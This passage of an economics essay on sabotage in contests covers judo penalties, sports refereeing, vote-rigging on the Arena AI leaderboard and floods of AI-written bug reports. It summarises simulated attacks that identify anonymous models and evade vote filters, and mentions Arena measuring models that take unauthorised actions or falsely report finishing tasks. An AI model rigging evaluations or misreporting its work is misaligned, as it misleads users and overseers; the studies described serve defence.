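In the 2014 game, an attack gives the stronger side a guaranteed payoff, so a risk-averse stronger side attacks at a lower level of threat. With the estimated risk aversion and no errors, the weaker side attacks about 12 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.2, instead of 20, and about 41 per cent at a cost of 0.6, instead of 60. If the weaker side is risk-neutral, it wins about 2 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 24 per cent at the higher one. Risk aversion therefore makes the stronger side safer at either cost, but a higher cost still hurts it. Goeree and colleagues warn against applying their estimates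 to losses. A failed attack leaves the weaker side worse off than when it started, so it is harder to say what a risk-averse weaker side would do.

### A free offence in judo

A change in judo's rules shows how professionals respond when sabotage is punished less severely. A judo fighter wins by throwing or holding an opponent, and a perfect throw ends the fight at once. Referees give a penalty (shido) for minor offences such as bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip, fighting too defensively or leaving the contest area. Balafoutas and colleagues count these offences as sabotage because they hinder the opponent without earning the offender any points.

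Until the end of 2008, a judo fighter's first shido (a minor penalty) gave the opponent a koka, the lowest score. In 2009, the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, so the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. A second shido still gave the opponent the next score above a koka, and a fighter who received a fourth still lost the fight.

Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 in Rio de Janeiro and 2009 in Rotterdam.

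| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more penalties | 10% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties more than doubled. They had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase doesn't continue an earlier trend. A perfect throw ends many fights early, which leaves less time to offend. In the other fights, the share of fighters with no penalty fell from 49.6 to 23.3 per cent.

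The large increase in fighters who received two or more penalties is harder to explain, because the rule change removed the consequences of only the first. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters committed their first offence earlier, the first time they were in trouble, and then had more of the fight left to offend again. If so, removing the consequences of a small offence can also increase offences that still have consequences.

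Referees may also have become readier to penalise because a first penalty no longer affected the score. The data record penalties, so they can't separate a change in fighting from a change in refereeing. The new rule also removed the reward for the smallest throws, which may have changed how people fought. Still, a doubling is large, and first offences came earlier, as one would expect if fighters were taking advantage of a first penalty that didn't affect the score.

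Spectators probably didn't benefit. The share of fights decided by attacking scores fell from 79.6 to 75.1 per cent. Balafoutas and colleagues also asked 115 people at a tournament in Amsterdam whether they wanted to see as many shido as possible. The average answer was 1.47 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Judo fighters with a lower world ranking committed more offences, and fighters of any ranking committed more against highly ranked opponents. The opponent's ranking mattered more than the offender's own. This fits Chen's and Münster's prediction that the best contestants attract the most sabotage, even though fighters can't choose whom to sabotage.

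The 2014 model predicts, more specifically, that when the cost of attacking falls, the weaker side will attack less and the stronger side more. Judo fighters of all abilities committed more offences after the change, and Balafoutas and colleagues found no significant difference between stronger and weaker fighters in how strongly they reacted. If anything, the estimates suggest that better fighters reacted slightly less, contrary to the model.

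This is evidence against applying the 2014 result to judo, but judo differs from the game in two important ways. A fighter who is behind can still win with a perfect throw in the last second, so the outcome still depends a lot on luck when fighters decide whether to break the rules. Fighters can also break the rules several times and respond to the opponent's last move. Judo is therefore closer to Lazear's model, in which lowering the cost of sabotage makes it more common. The study also doesn't compare how often the lower-ranked fighter won before and after the change, which is the outcome that matters most for the 2014 result.

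### Bigger rewards and extra referees

Spanish football changed the prize rather than the cost of sabotage, raising the reward for a win from two points to three. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010), in *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, found that teams in the lead then became more likely to commit offences that get a player sent off. They take this as support for Lazear's theory. A draw is worth one point, so a leading team that conceded an equaliser now lost two points instead of one, while the team that scored it still gained one.

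The finding also fits the 2014 model. A larger prize lowers the cost of an attack relative to the prize, so the stronger side should attack more often to protect its lead. The two theories differ on how the trailing team responds when the prize rises. It should attack less in the 2014 model but has no reason to cut back in Lazear's theory.

In the late 1990s, the National Hockey League in North America used one referee in some games and two in others, which let researchers test whether a higher chance of getting caught deters players from offending. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little sign that players offended less when there was a second referee. But the second referee had hardly increased the chance of a penalty, so Levitt concluded that the experiment provided little evidence about deterrence. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*,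 studied the 1999–2000 season and found that a second referee increased enforcement but did not significantly deter players.

This does not support the inspection game, in which inspectors can relax when offenders hold back. A hockey league decides how many referees to use before the game starts, and when enforcement is fixed in advance, making it stricter should reduce offending. If it didn't, the players may have been too absorbed in the game to notice, or the extra risk of being caught may have been too small to matter.

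In judo too, the federation publishes the penalties in advance, and outside referees apply them whether offences are common or rare. Sport can therefore show how people respond to penalties for sabotage that somebody else sets and enforces, as when a contest organiser commits to a penalty and keeps checking. It can't show what happens when the organiser stops checking because attacks seem to have become rare, or when only rivals guard against attacks, at their own expense.

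## Public-vote leaderboards: sabotage of AI evaluations

Arena is the best-known leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor enters a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and learns the models' names only after voting.

Such a leaderboard is probably the closest counterpart in AI to the 2014 game. Only one model can be first, everyone can see the standings, and a voter can easily get a new identity.

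### From votes to ranks

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the first should win a vote between them with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead makes the higher-rated model the favourite by about ten to one. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4 per cent of votes, so a few votes can decide the order of two closely matched models. In one set of Arena data, researchers at MIT and IBM could change which model came first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Because the formula fits all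 the ratings at once, a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third.

### How many votes move a model

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. Some of the leaderboard's organisers were co-authors. Hiding the models' names offered little protection, since the researchers could tell with over 95 per cent accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. Their simulated attacker votes only when that model appears, so it cannot use most of the pairs it views.

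| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Pairs of answers viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader falls to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second rises to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth rises to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th rises to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Pushing the leader down takes about as many votes as lifting the runner-up. But Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can promote its own model far more easily than it can harm a rival's, because it knows its own model better. Promotion also improves a developer's position against every rival at once, which is why Konrad expects little sabotage in a contest with many contestants.

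An attacker can raise its model further by also voting on pairs that don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 such votes, about 1.2 per cent of the total, raised models by about ten places on average. These models started at around 92nd out of 129, where places are easier to gain than at the top. The gain also depends on the attacker always knowing which models it is judging. When it could identify them in only half of the pairs, the gain fell to between four and six places.

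*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, uses about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. Choosing questions that suited a model raised it by up to 15 places, and so did entering extra models that happened to help it. Combining these two approaches raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models gained more than ten. Neither approach needs dishonest votes, so a filter designed to catch them could miss both.

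Fleisig and colleagues find that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so moving a model up two or three places there might take around 100,000 votes. The coding and search leaderboards have about as many votes as the simulated leaderboard and should be about as easy to manipulate.

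Dishonest votes also change a new model's rating more, because it has fewer votes in total. Arena can list a model once it has 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a model has won half of its first 1,000 votes against opponents with the same rating, 50 dishonest votes for it would add about 17 points to its rating. If it has won half of 50,000 votes against such opponents, the same 50 would add about a third of a point.

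All three studies were simulations, and none of the researchers tried to change the live rankings.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into one-off preparation, the accounts the attacker needs, and each action the attacker takes. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so nearly all the cost is preparation, which they estimate at no more than $440. The actual cost was always higher because Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. Arena was adding logins and further bot tests when the study appeared.

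A login requirement makes each account more expensive for an attacker, but most honest visitors pay nothing because they already have an email address. Limiting how many pairs each account can view then forces the attacker to buy more accounts. The study gives no price for an account, but suppose it is $1 and the attacker has to view 45,000 pairs, as in the move from second to first. The accounts would cost $450 if each could view 100 pairs and $4,500 if each could view ten. The average user in the data had cast only 3.5 votes, so a fairly low limit would probably inconvenience few people.

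Ignoring votes on previously used questions would be a more expensive obstacle for attackers. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would add about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for 45,000 pairs. This estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues found that their manipulation still worked on new questions without fresh preparation.

Filters reduce the chance that an attack succeeds rather than increasing the resources it requires. In Min and colleagues' tests, suspending accounts that kept voting the same way removed 80 per cent of the gain from one crude strategy. Discarding improbable results cut the gain from the best strategies from nine or ten places to six or seven, but this also throws away honest votes for an underdog. A third filter was designed to detect unusual voters, but an attacker could reduce its detection rate to 20 per cent by giving up less than 15 per cent of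 the gain.

Huang and colleagues could detect attackers who voted in line with the public ranking to look normal, but only by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking. They also concede that an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote, which would be almost impossible to prevent.

The value of a higher rank is harder to estimate. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Fleisig and colleagues say that rankings affect publicity, funding and revenue, but none of these sources gives a dollar value for a particular place. If first place were worth $1 million to a developer, an attack costing $4,500 would have a *q* of 0.0045, and even the $99,000 attack would have a *q* of only about 0.1. Unless first place is worth much less than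 $1 million, the cost of accounts alone won't deter anyone.

The risk of exposure may make the cost of an attack differ greatly between contestants, even when they all face the same login requirements. If a scandal would cost a company $50 million, a 2 per cent chance of getting caught adds $1 million to the expected cost of an attack. A small developer has less to lose, and an enthusiastic fan of one company's models may have nothing to lose.

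### Gaining rank without attacking anyone

The best-documented disputes about Arena concern developers who improved their own position. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

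Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can raise that score through luck alone. After 1,000 votes, chance typically shifts a model's rating by about 11 points. If a developer tests 27 identical versions with 1,000 votes each, the best will score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the excess falls to about 13 points. These are rough calculations that assume evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known.

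LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It rejected a claim of more than 100 points because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. This estimate of 11 points looks about right for the gain from luck alone, but real versions differ, and a developer that tests 27 of them also learns which one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

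Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies received more of the data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a fixed set of Arena-style questions. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored that test. It also said that private testing was open to every developer and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024.

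Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena says Cohere had itself tested nine models privately.

Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. It ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and users soon noticed that the public version behaved differently. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company "should have made it clearer" what it was. To have a model listed on the leaderboard before its official release, a developer must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. The rules for anonymous tests don't include this condition, and developers may still test several versions that way.

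Neither practice is sabotage of a rival, since Meta didn't interfere with anyone else's model or cast false votes. It found out what voters liked and supplied it, as contestants in most competitions try to do, but the voters thought they were judging a product they could use.

There seems to be no documented case of one developer using dishonest votes to sabotage another on Arena. The organisers told Huang and colleagues that, as of January 2025, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Arena describes several new filters in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers rule changes up to October 2026, but doesn't seem to attribute any of them to such an attack. This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the votes in a successful attack would look ordinary.

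### Fitting the 2014 model to a leaderboard

The terms of the model translate as follows.

| In the 2014 model | On a public-vote leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Prize | A higher rank, especially first place, and the publicity it brings |
| Stronger and weaker side | Developers whose models would rank higher and lower on honest votes |
| Attack | A batch of dishonest votes |
| Attack cost, *q* | Preparation, accounts, labour and the risk of exposure |
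| Damage, *d* | The part of a rival's lead that the votes remove |
| Success probability, *s* | The chance that the votes get past the filters |
| Response by the stronger side | Dishonest votes of its own |

One important difference is that the size of an attack is fixed in the 2014 game, whereas a developer can buy more dishonest votes. Economists call a contest an all-pay auction if the highest spender wins and nobody gets their money back. The calculation below is original and applies that model to two developers on a leaderboard without filters.

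Let *q* be the cost, as a share of the prize, of enough dishonest votes to cancel the stronger side's lead. The weaker side wins if it spends more than *q* plus whatever the stronger side spends. It will never spend more than the prize is worth, so the stronger side can guarantee a win by spending 1 − *q*, for a net gain of *q*.

In equilibrium, each side buys no votes with probability *q*. Otherwise, the weaker side spends between *q* and 1 and the stronger side between 0 and 1 − *q*, with every amount in its range equally likely. Each side is indifferent between the amounts it might spend. The weaker side wins with probability (1 − *q*²)/2, which falls as the cost rises.

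If the organiser limits each side to twice as many dishonest votes as it takes to cancel the lead, for example by restricting accounts, the stronger side can make itself safe at a cost of *q*. As long as *q* is below 0.5, the weaker side attacks with probability *q* and the stronger side with probability 1 − *q*, as in the 2014 game. The weaker side wins with probability 1.5*q*², which rises with the cost.

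| | No limit, *q* = 0.1 | No limit, *q* = 0.4 | Limit, *q* = 0.1 | Limit, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side attacks | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Stronger side attacks | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Weaker side wins | 50% | 42% | 2% | 24% |
| Total payoff | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The limit helps the stronger side at either cost. Making votes more expensive helps that side when there is no limit but harms it when there is one. An organiser that already limits the size of attacks could therefore harm the stronger side by also making votes more expensive, if rivals do defend themselves with dishonest votes.

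Leading developers probably don't counterattack on public-vote leaderboards. They can't see who is voting against them, and buying votes as a precaution would expose them to the same scandal as the attacker. Cohere's staff responded to what they saw as unfair treatment by studying the organiser's data and publishing the results, which is much more like an audit than a counterattack.

### When the organiser does the defending

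Arena itself does most of the defending, so the audit version of the model fits better. In the earlier example, attacks were just as common when the attack cost was higher, but more went undetected because the organiser audited less. This would happen on a leaderboard only if the organiser relaxed its checks once logins and other obstacles had raised the cost of attacks.

There is little sign of that so far. On 17 September 2025, Arena introduced a filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal which model wrote them, and the rankings hardly changed. An automatic filter that checks every vote is also closer to a commitment than to an occasional audit. If would-be attackers know it will keep running, a higher attack cost should deter them in the usual way.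 The perverse result could still apply to staff investigations, which cost money each time and are easy to cut when nothing seems wrong.

Arena has good reason to protect its reputation. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026). But since September 2025 it has also sold evaluation services to AI model developers. An organiser may lose more by publicly accusing a customer than by missing an attack. In the audit model, an organiser that cares less about missed attacks tolerates more of them.

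Some of Arena's other changes reduce the damage an attack can do, as Naroditskiy and colleagues recommend. Since 18 September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two random models. This substantially increased the number of daily votes, and each dishonest vote has less effect when there are more honest ones.

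Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the formula so that wins by low-ranked models count for less. In their simulation, this cut the largest gain from entering extra models from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change would mainly prevent extreme cases.

Arena has also started to rank models on more than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI systems that carry out tasks, using signals such as whether people download the files they produce or ask for another attempt. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions or falsely report that they have finished a task. Faking these signals may take more work than faking a vote, but none of the three simulations tested this. Successful faking could also do more harm, because people might trust an unsafe model.

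Outsiders can check only part of this. In its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Arena's later policy says that it releases a fraction of its data. The published votes examined in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify the voters, so a rival that suspects an attack can't tell from them whether a thousand votes came from a thousand accounts or from one.

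## Bug bounties: making a report more expensive to submit

In a bug bounty, a participant, usually called a hunter or researcher, sends the organiser a report describing a suspected flaw in its software and how to reproduce it. Reviewers then triage the report, checking whether the flaw exists, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. If the flaw is real and new, the organiser pays according to its severity. A second person who reports the same flaw usually gets nothing.

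In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) use Google's own records to study its programmes and write that most reports don't lead to a bug in any product. Google paid 632 people across all its programmes in 2023.

Rejecting a report can take much longer than writing one. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices and applications. In 2025 its security team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers.

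### How junk reports crowd out real ones

Suppose reviewers can check 50 reports a month and 60 arrive, ten of which describe real flaws. If the reviewers can't tell in advance which ones are good, they find about eight of the ten. If 60 more reports arrive that look just as plausible but are all wrong, they find only about four. This hurts the other hunters as much as throwing away half of their good reports would.

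The people who sent the extra 60 reports may have meant no harm. They may have hoped for a reward or believed an AI model's output. But their reports, like sabotage, lower other people's results and slow down the judging. Someone who wanted a flaw to stay unfixed could send such reports on purpose, and reviewers would struggle to tell that person from the rest.

Obvious junk does little damage because reviewers can close it quickly. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, writes that the damaging reports are the ones that look right and take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Ellis says Bugcrowd designed its queues so that reviewers would almost never dismiss a real flaw. Every plausible report therefore got a proper check, which worked as long as plausible but wrong reports were rare.

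### What happened when reports became cheap

If the reward for a bug is $1,000 and a convincing report takes $50 worth of time to write, reporting a suspected flaw pays only if the suspicion has at least a 5 per cent chance of being right. If an AI model writes the report for $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. An organiser who received only reports with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and spent $100 checking each, would spend $100,000 on average for each real flaw.

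Something like this happened to curl. In his July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that only about 5 per cent of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, reported later that month that the number of reports had since fallen substantially. Stenberg did not attribute the whole drop to the end of the rewards, since the change of platform might have confused some senders. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports.

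Other projects restricted reports at about the same time. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, received more poor reports during the holidays at the end of 2025 than its team could handle. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts the project, counted over 30 invalid ones. Node.js first required a minimum reputation score on HackerOne. On 19 February it stopped accepting reports there from newcomers without a score and asked them to contact its team on Slack instead, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, suspended payments and now ignores reports unless the sender has checked them by hand and included screenshots as proof, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

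The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused on 27 March 2026 for a different reason. HackerOne, which ran it, said AI was helping people find flaws faster, which had upset the balance between finding and fixing them. The fund had been spending 80 per cent of its rewards on finding flaws and 20 per cent on repairs. Node.js had relied on this money and had to stop paying bug hunters.

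### Better reports, and more of them

Junk reports to curl had practically disappeared by spring. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that 15 or 16 per cent of reports were now confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Together these figures imply that curl was learning of a genuine vulnerability about once a week, up from about once every six weeks.

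Better AI tools are a more likely explanation than the end of the bounty. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change, and not all of those projects had stopped paying for reports. The timing does suggest that money is no longer the main reason people send reports to curl, because they now send more of them without being paid.

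Not everyone has recovered. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about its own products through its open-source bounty because so many automated reports were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI-generated material was affecting the largest projects most and that their maintainers worried most about burnout, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

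The work of reviewing reports has grown even where their quality has improved. According to figures Ellis relays from a talk by Joe Miller, Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42 per cent and has fallen to 24. At an hour each, those reports still take 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time engineers. At the old volume, even a 42 per cent share would have taken only about 420 hours.

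Good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones, Stenberg said in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he was working longer hours than ever before and that his wife was worried. In October, curl received about ten a day for a stretch, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Every report in the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, but Stenberg objects to calling them slop because most were accurate (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

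In response, curl has required people since 26 October to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. Only reports of serious flaws, fewer than one in ten, stay private.

The largest known backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which isn't a bounty. The AI company Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to look for flaws in important software using its models. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 findings, but only 7,349 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger, according to counts by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

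| Findings in the public ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 per cent of the flaws that reached maintainers are marked as fixed. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. These figures leave out part of the benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the models to repair their own software quietly, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes.

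Checking is a bottleneck for Anthropic as well. In October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets projects ask for scans and check the results themselves. Curl joined, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and in one case the suggested fix would have created the flaw described in the report. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) judged the reports to be high quality but thought they classed far too many things as vulnerabilities. He might leave the service if the findings stay this trivial.

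Anthropic wasn't after a reward, so ending rewards would not have reduced this flow of reports. A modest submission charge would not have discouraged such a wealthy company either. Charges and reputation rules work best against people who send many reports hoping that one will earn a reward, and those people seem to have become a smaller part of curl's problem.

### Charging for a report

An organiser can make weak reports unprofitable by asking for a deposit and returning it if the flaw is real. Let *v* be the chance that a hunter's suspicion is right, *R* the reward, *D* the deposit and *f* the cost of writing the report. Sending it without checking is worthwhile if *vR* − (1 − *v*)*D* − *f* is more than zero, or

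*v* > (*f* + *D*)/(*R* + *D*).

The table applies this to a $1,000 reward and a report that costs $1 to write. The organiser again spends $100 on each check.

| | No charge | $100 deposit | $100 fee, never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance worth sending in | 0.1% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Checking cost per real flaw at that chance | $100,000 | about $1,100 | about $1,000 |
| Cost to a hunter who is certain | $1 | $1 | $101 |

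The deposit deters reports that are unlikely to be valid almost as well as the fee does, but it costs nothing to a hunter who has found a real flaw, as long as the reviewers judge correctly. As with the entry fees discussed earlier, the size of a charge matters less than whether honest people also have to pay it.

A deposit can also give hunters a reason to check their own work. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models hunters who divide their effort between finding suspected flaws and validating them. These hunters validate too little because the organiser bears the burden of invalid reports.

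In the example above, a hunter who is 10 per cent sure of his report and pays no deposit will check it first only if checking costs him less than 90 cents. His checking would save the organiser $90 on average. With a $100 deposit, he will check if it costs him less than about $91. In general, a deposit equal to the organiser's cost of checking makes a hunter check first whenever it is efficient for him to do so.

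Laszka and colleagues compare existing ways of encouraging validation and propose one that lets each hunter choose how much to do. This flexibility is useful because some hunters may find many unusual flaws but be slow to confirm them, and requiring the same accuracy from everyone would make them spend too much time on confirmation.

Deposits give the organiser a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a report counts and keeps the money if it doesn't. Curl's maintainers have good reasons for raising the standard for a low-severity vulnerability, but a company that did the same while keeping the deposits on rejected reports would look suspicious. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified a real problem, yet 40 would have lost their deposits under a strict rule. It would be fairer to keep a deposit only when the report identified no real problem. Hunters who submit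 duplicates should also get their deposits back, since they can't see what others have already reported.

A deposit also needs to be paired with a reward that can offset the expected loss. At curl's spring confirmation rate, someone who paid a $100 deposit for each report would lose about $85 per report on average. Because curl pays no reward, volunteers who report flaws as a favour would probably stop.

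### Reputation, limits and identity

Organisers have mostly chosen restrictions that don't involve money. These also affect honest newcomers differently from people who send junk in bulk.

| | Honest newcomer | Bulk sender of junk |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Needs the money in advance | Loses it on nearly every report |
| Reputation threshold | Has no record yet | Needs a fresh account once his record is bad |
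| Submission limit | Hardly notices with one flaw to report | Needs many accounts |
| Identity check | Gives up anonymity | Can't easily open more accounts |
| Invitation only | Can't take part | Can't take part |

HackerOne's reputation score, Signal, is an average based on the outcomes of a hunter's earlier reports. Organisers can require a minimum score, and Node.js chose 1.0. According to HackerOne, hunters below the minimum can normally still send a few trial reports, so newcomers aren't shut out completely. But someone who can open more accounts may get new trial reports with each one. Reputation rules and submission limits therefore depend on checking identity, or at least on accounts that take time to acquire. In February, Stenberg wanted both a limit on the rate of reports and a minimum account age.

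Programmes that pay usually learn who a hunter is when they send the money, which is too late to deter people whose reports never earn a payment. Checking identity earlier would catch them, but some honest hunters prefer a pseudonym, especially if they live where the law on security research is unclear.

Ellis considers limits on entry acceptable as a temporary measure but wrong as a permanent solution. A flaw is a risk no matter who finds it, and if that person can't report it, the next person to find it may not want to. Whether a restriction helps depends on how many reports the reviewers can handle. Suppose that in the earlier month, with ten real flaws among 120 reports, a reputation threshold had stopped 80 per cent of the junk and 30 per cent of the good reports.

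| Real flaws found | No threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can check 50 reports | 4 | 7 |
| Reviewers can check 120 reports | 10 | 7 |

The threshold helps an overloaded team, but it makes a team with enough reviewers miss three real flaws, so for that team the higher cost backfires. This supports Ellis's advice to improve triage first and agrees with the audit model, in which making checks cheaper helped more reliably than making attacks costlier. Improving triage is hard for volunteers, though. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that outsiders can do little to help with triage unless the maintainers already trust them.

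### Larger rewards and more searchers

Organisers can also change what a good report earns. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest category unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the months before and after and found that reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. The total number of bugs rose by 37 per cent, but the evidence that the larger rewards caused this increase is weaker.

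Established hunters turned to more valuable targets, and a small group of very productive newcomers arrived, though the total number of newcomers did not change. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws by accident or look for them as a hobby, and that a bigger reward hardly affects them once reporting is worth the trouble. If so, they are also the most likely to give up when reporting becomes harder. Raising both the rewards and the barriers would then leave a programme with mostly professionals.

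The data end in 2024, before AI-written reports became a serious problem. A larger reward also makes it more attractive to submit reports that are unlikely to be right. In the example without a deposit, tripling the reward to $3,000 makes it worthwhile to submit a suspicion that has a one-in-3,000 chance of being right.

The economist Hans Gersbach and co-authors study how many people an organiser should invite to search. In their model, described in *Crowdsearch* (2023), hunters have different search costs, which only they know, and each decides whether looking for a flaw is worth the effort. A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose a flaw exists, each searcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and one of those who find it gets $10,000. With *n* searchers, the expected reward for each is

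$10,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/*n*.

That comes to $439 with 20 searchers and $199 with 50. If searching costs $439, only 20 people will search, however many the organiser invites. They find the flaw 88 per cent of the time and send two reports of it on average. If AI reduces the cost to $199, 50 people search, and they find the flaw almost every time but send five reports of it on average. People who use similar AI tools tend to find the same things, so in practice the chance of finding the flaw would rise less than this, and duplicates would be at least as common.

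*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), also by Gersbach and co-authors, proposes planting a fake flaw in the software and paying whoever finds it. This gives hunters who doubt that any flaws remain a reason to look, and they may find real ones while searching. In the model, one planted flaw is enough. Reviewers would recognise reports of it at once, so checking them would take little work. The idea seems less useful to a project like curl, which already has plenty of people searching.

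### Bounties for AI models

AI companies run ordinary security bounties and separate ones for jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI opened a public security bounty in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000 and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. Jailbreaks did not qualify. Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, was also public and paid up to $30,000, including bonuses, for reports such as how to make an AI product take a harmful action in a user's account. It also excluded jailbreaks, which Google asked people to report through the products themselves because those reports include details its teams need, such as the model version and the conversation.

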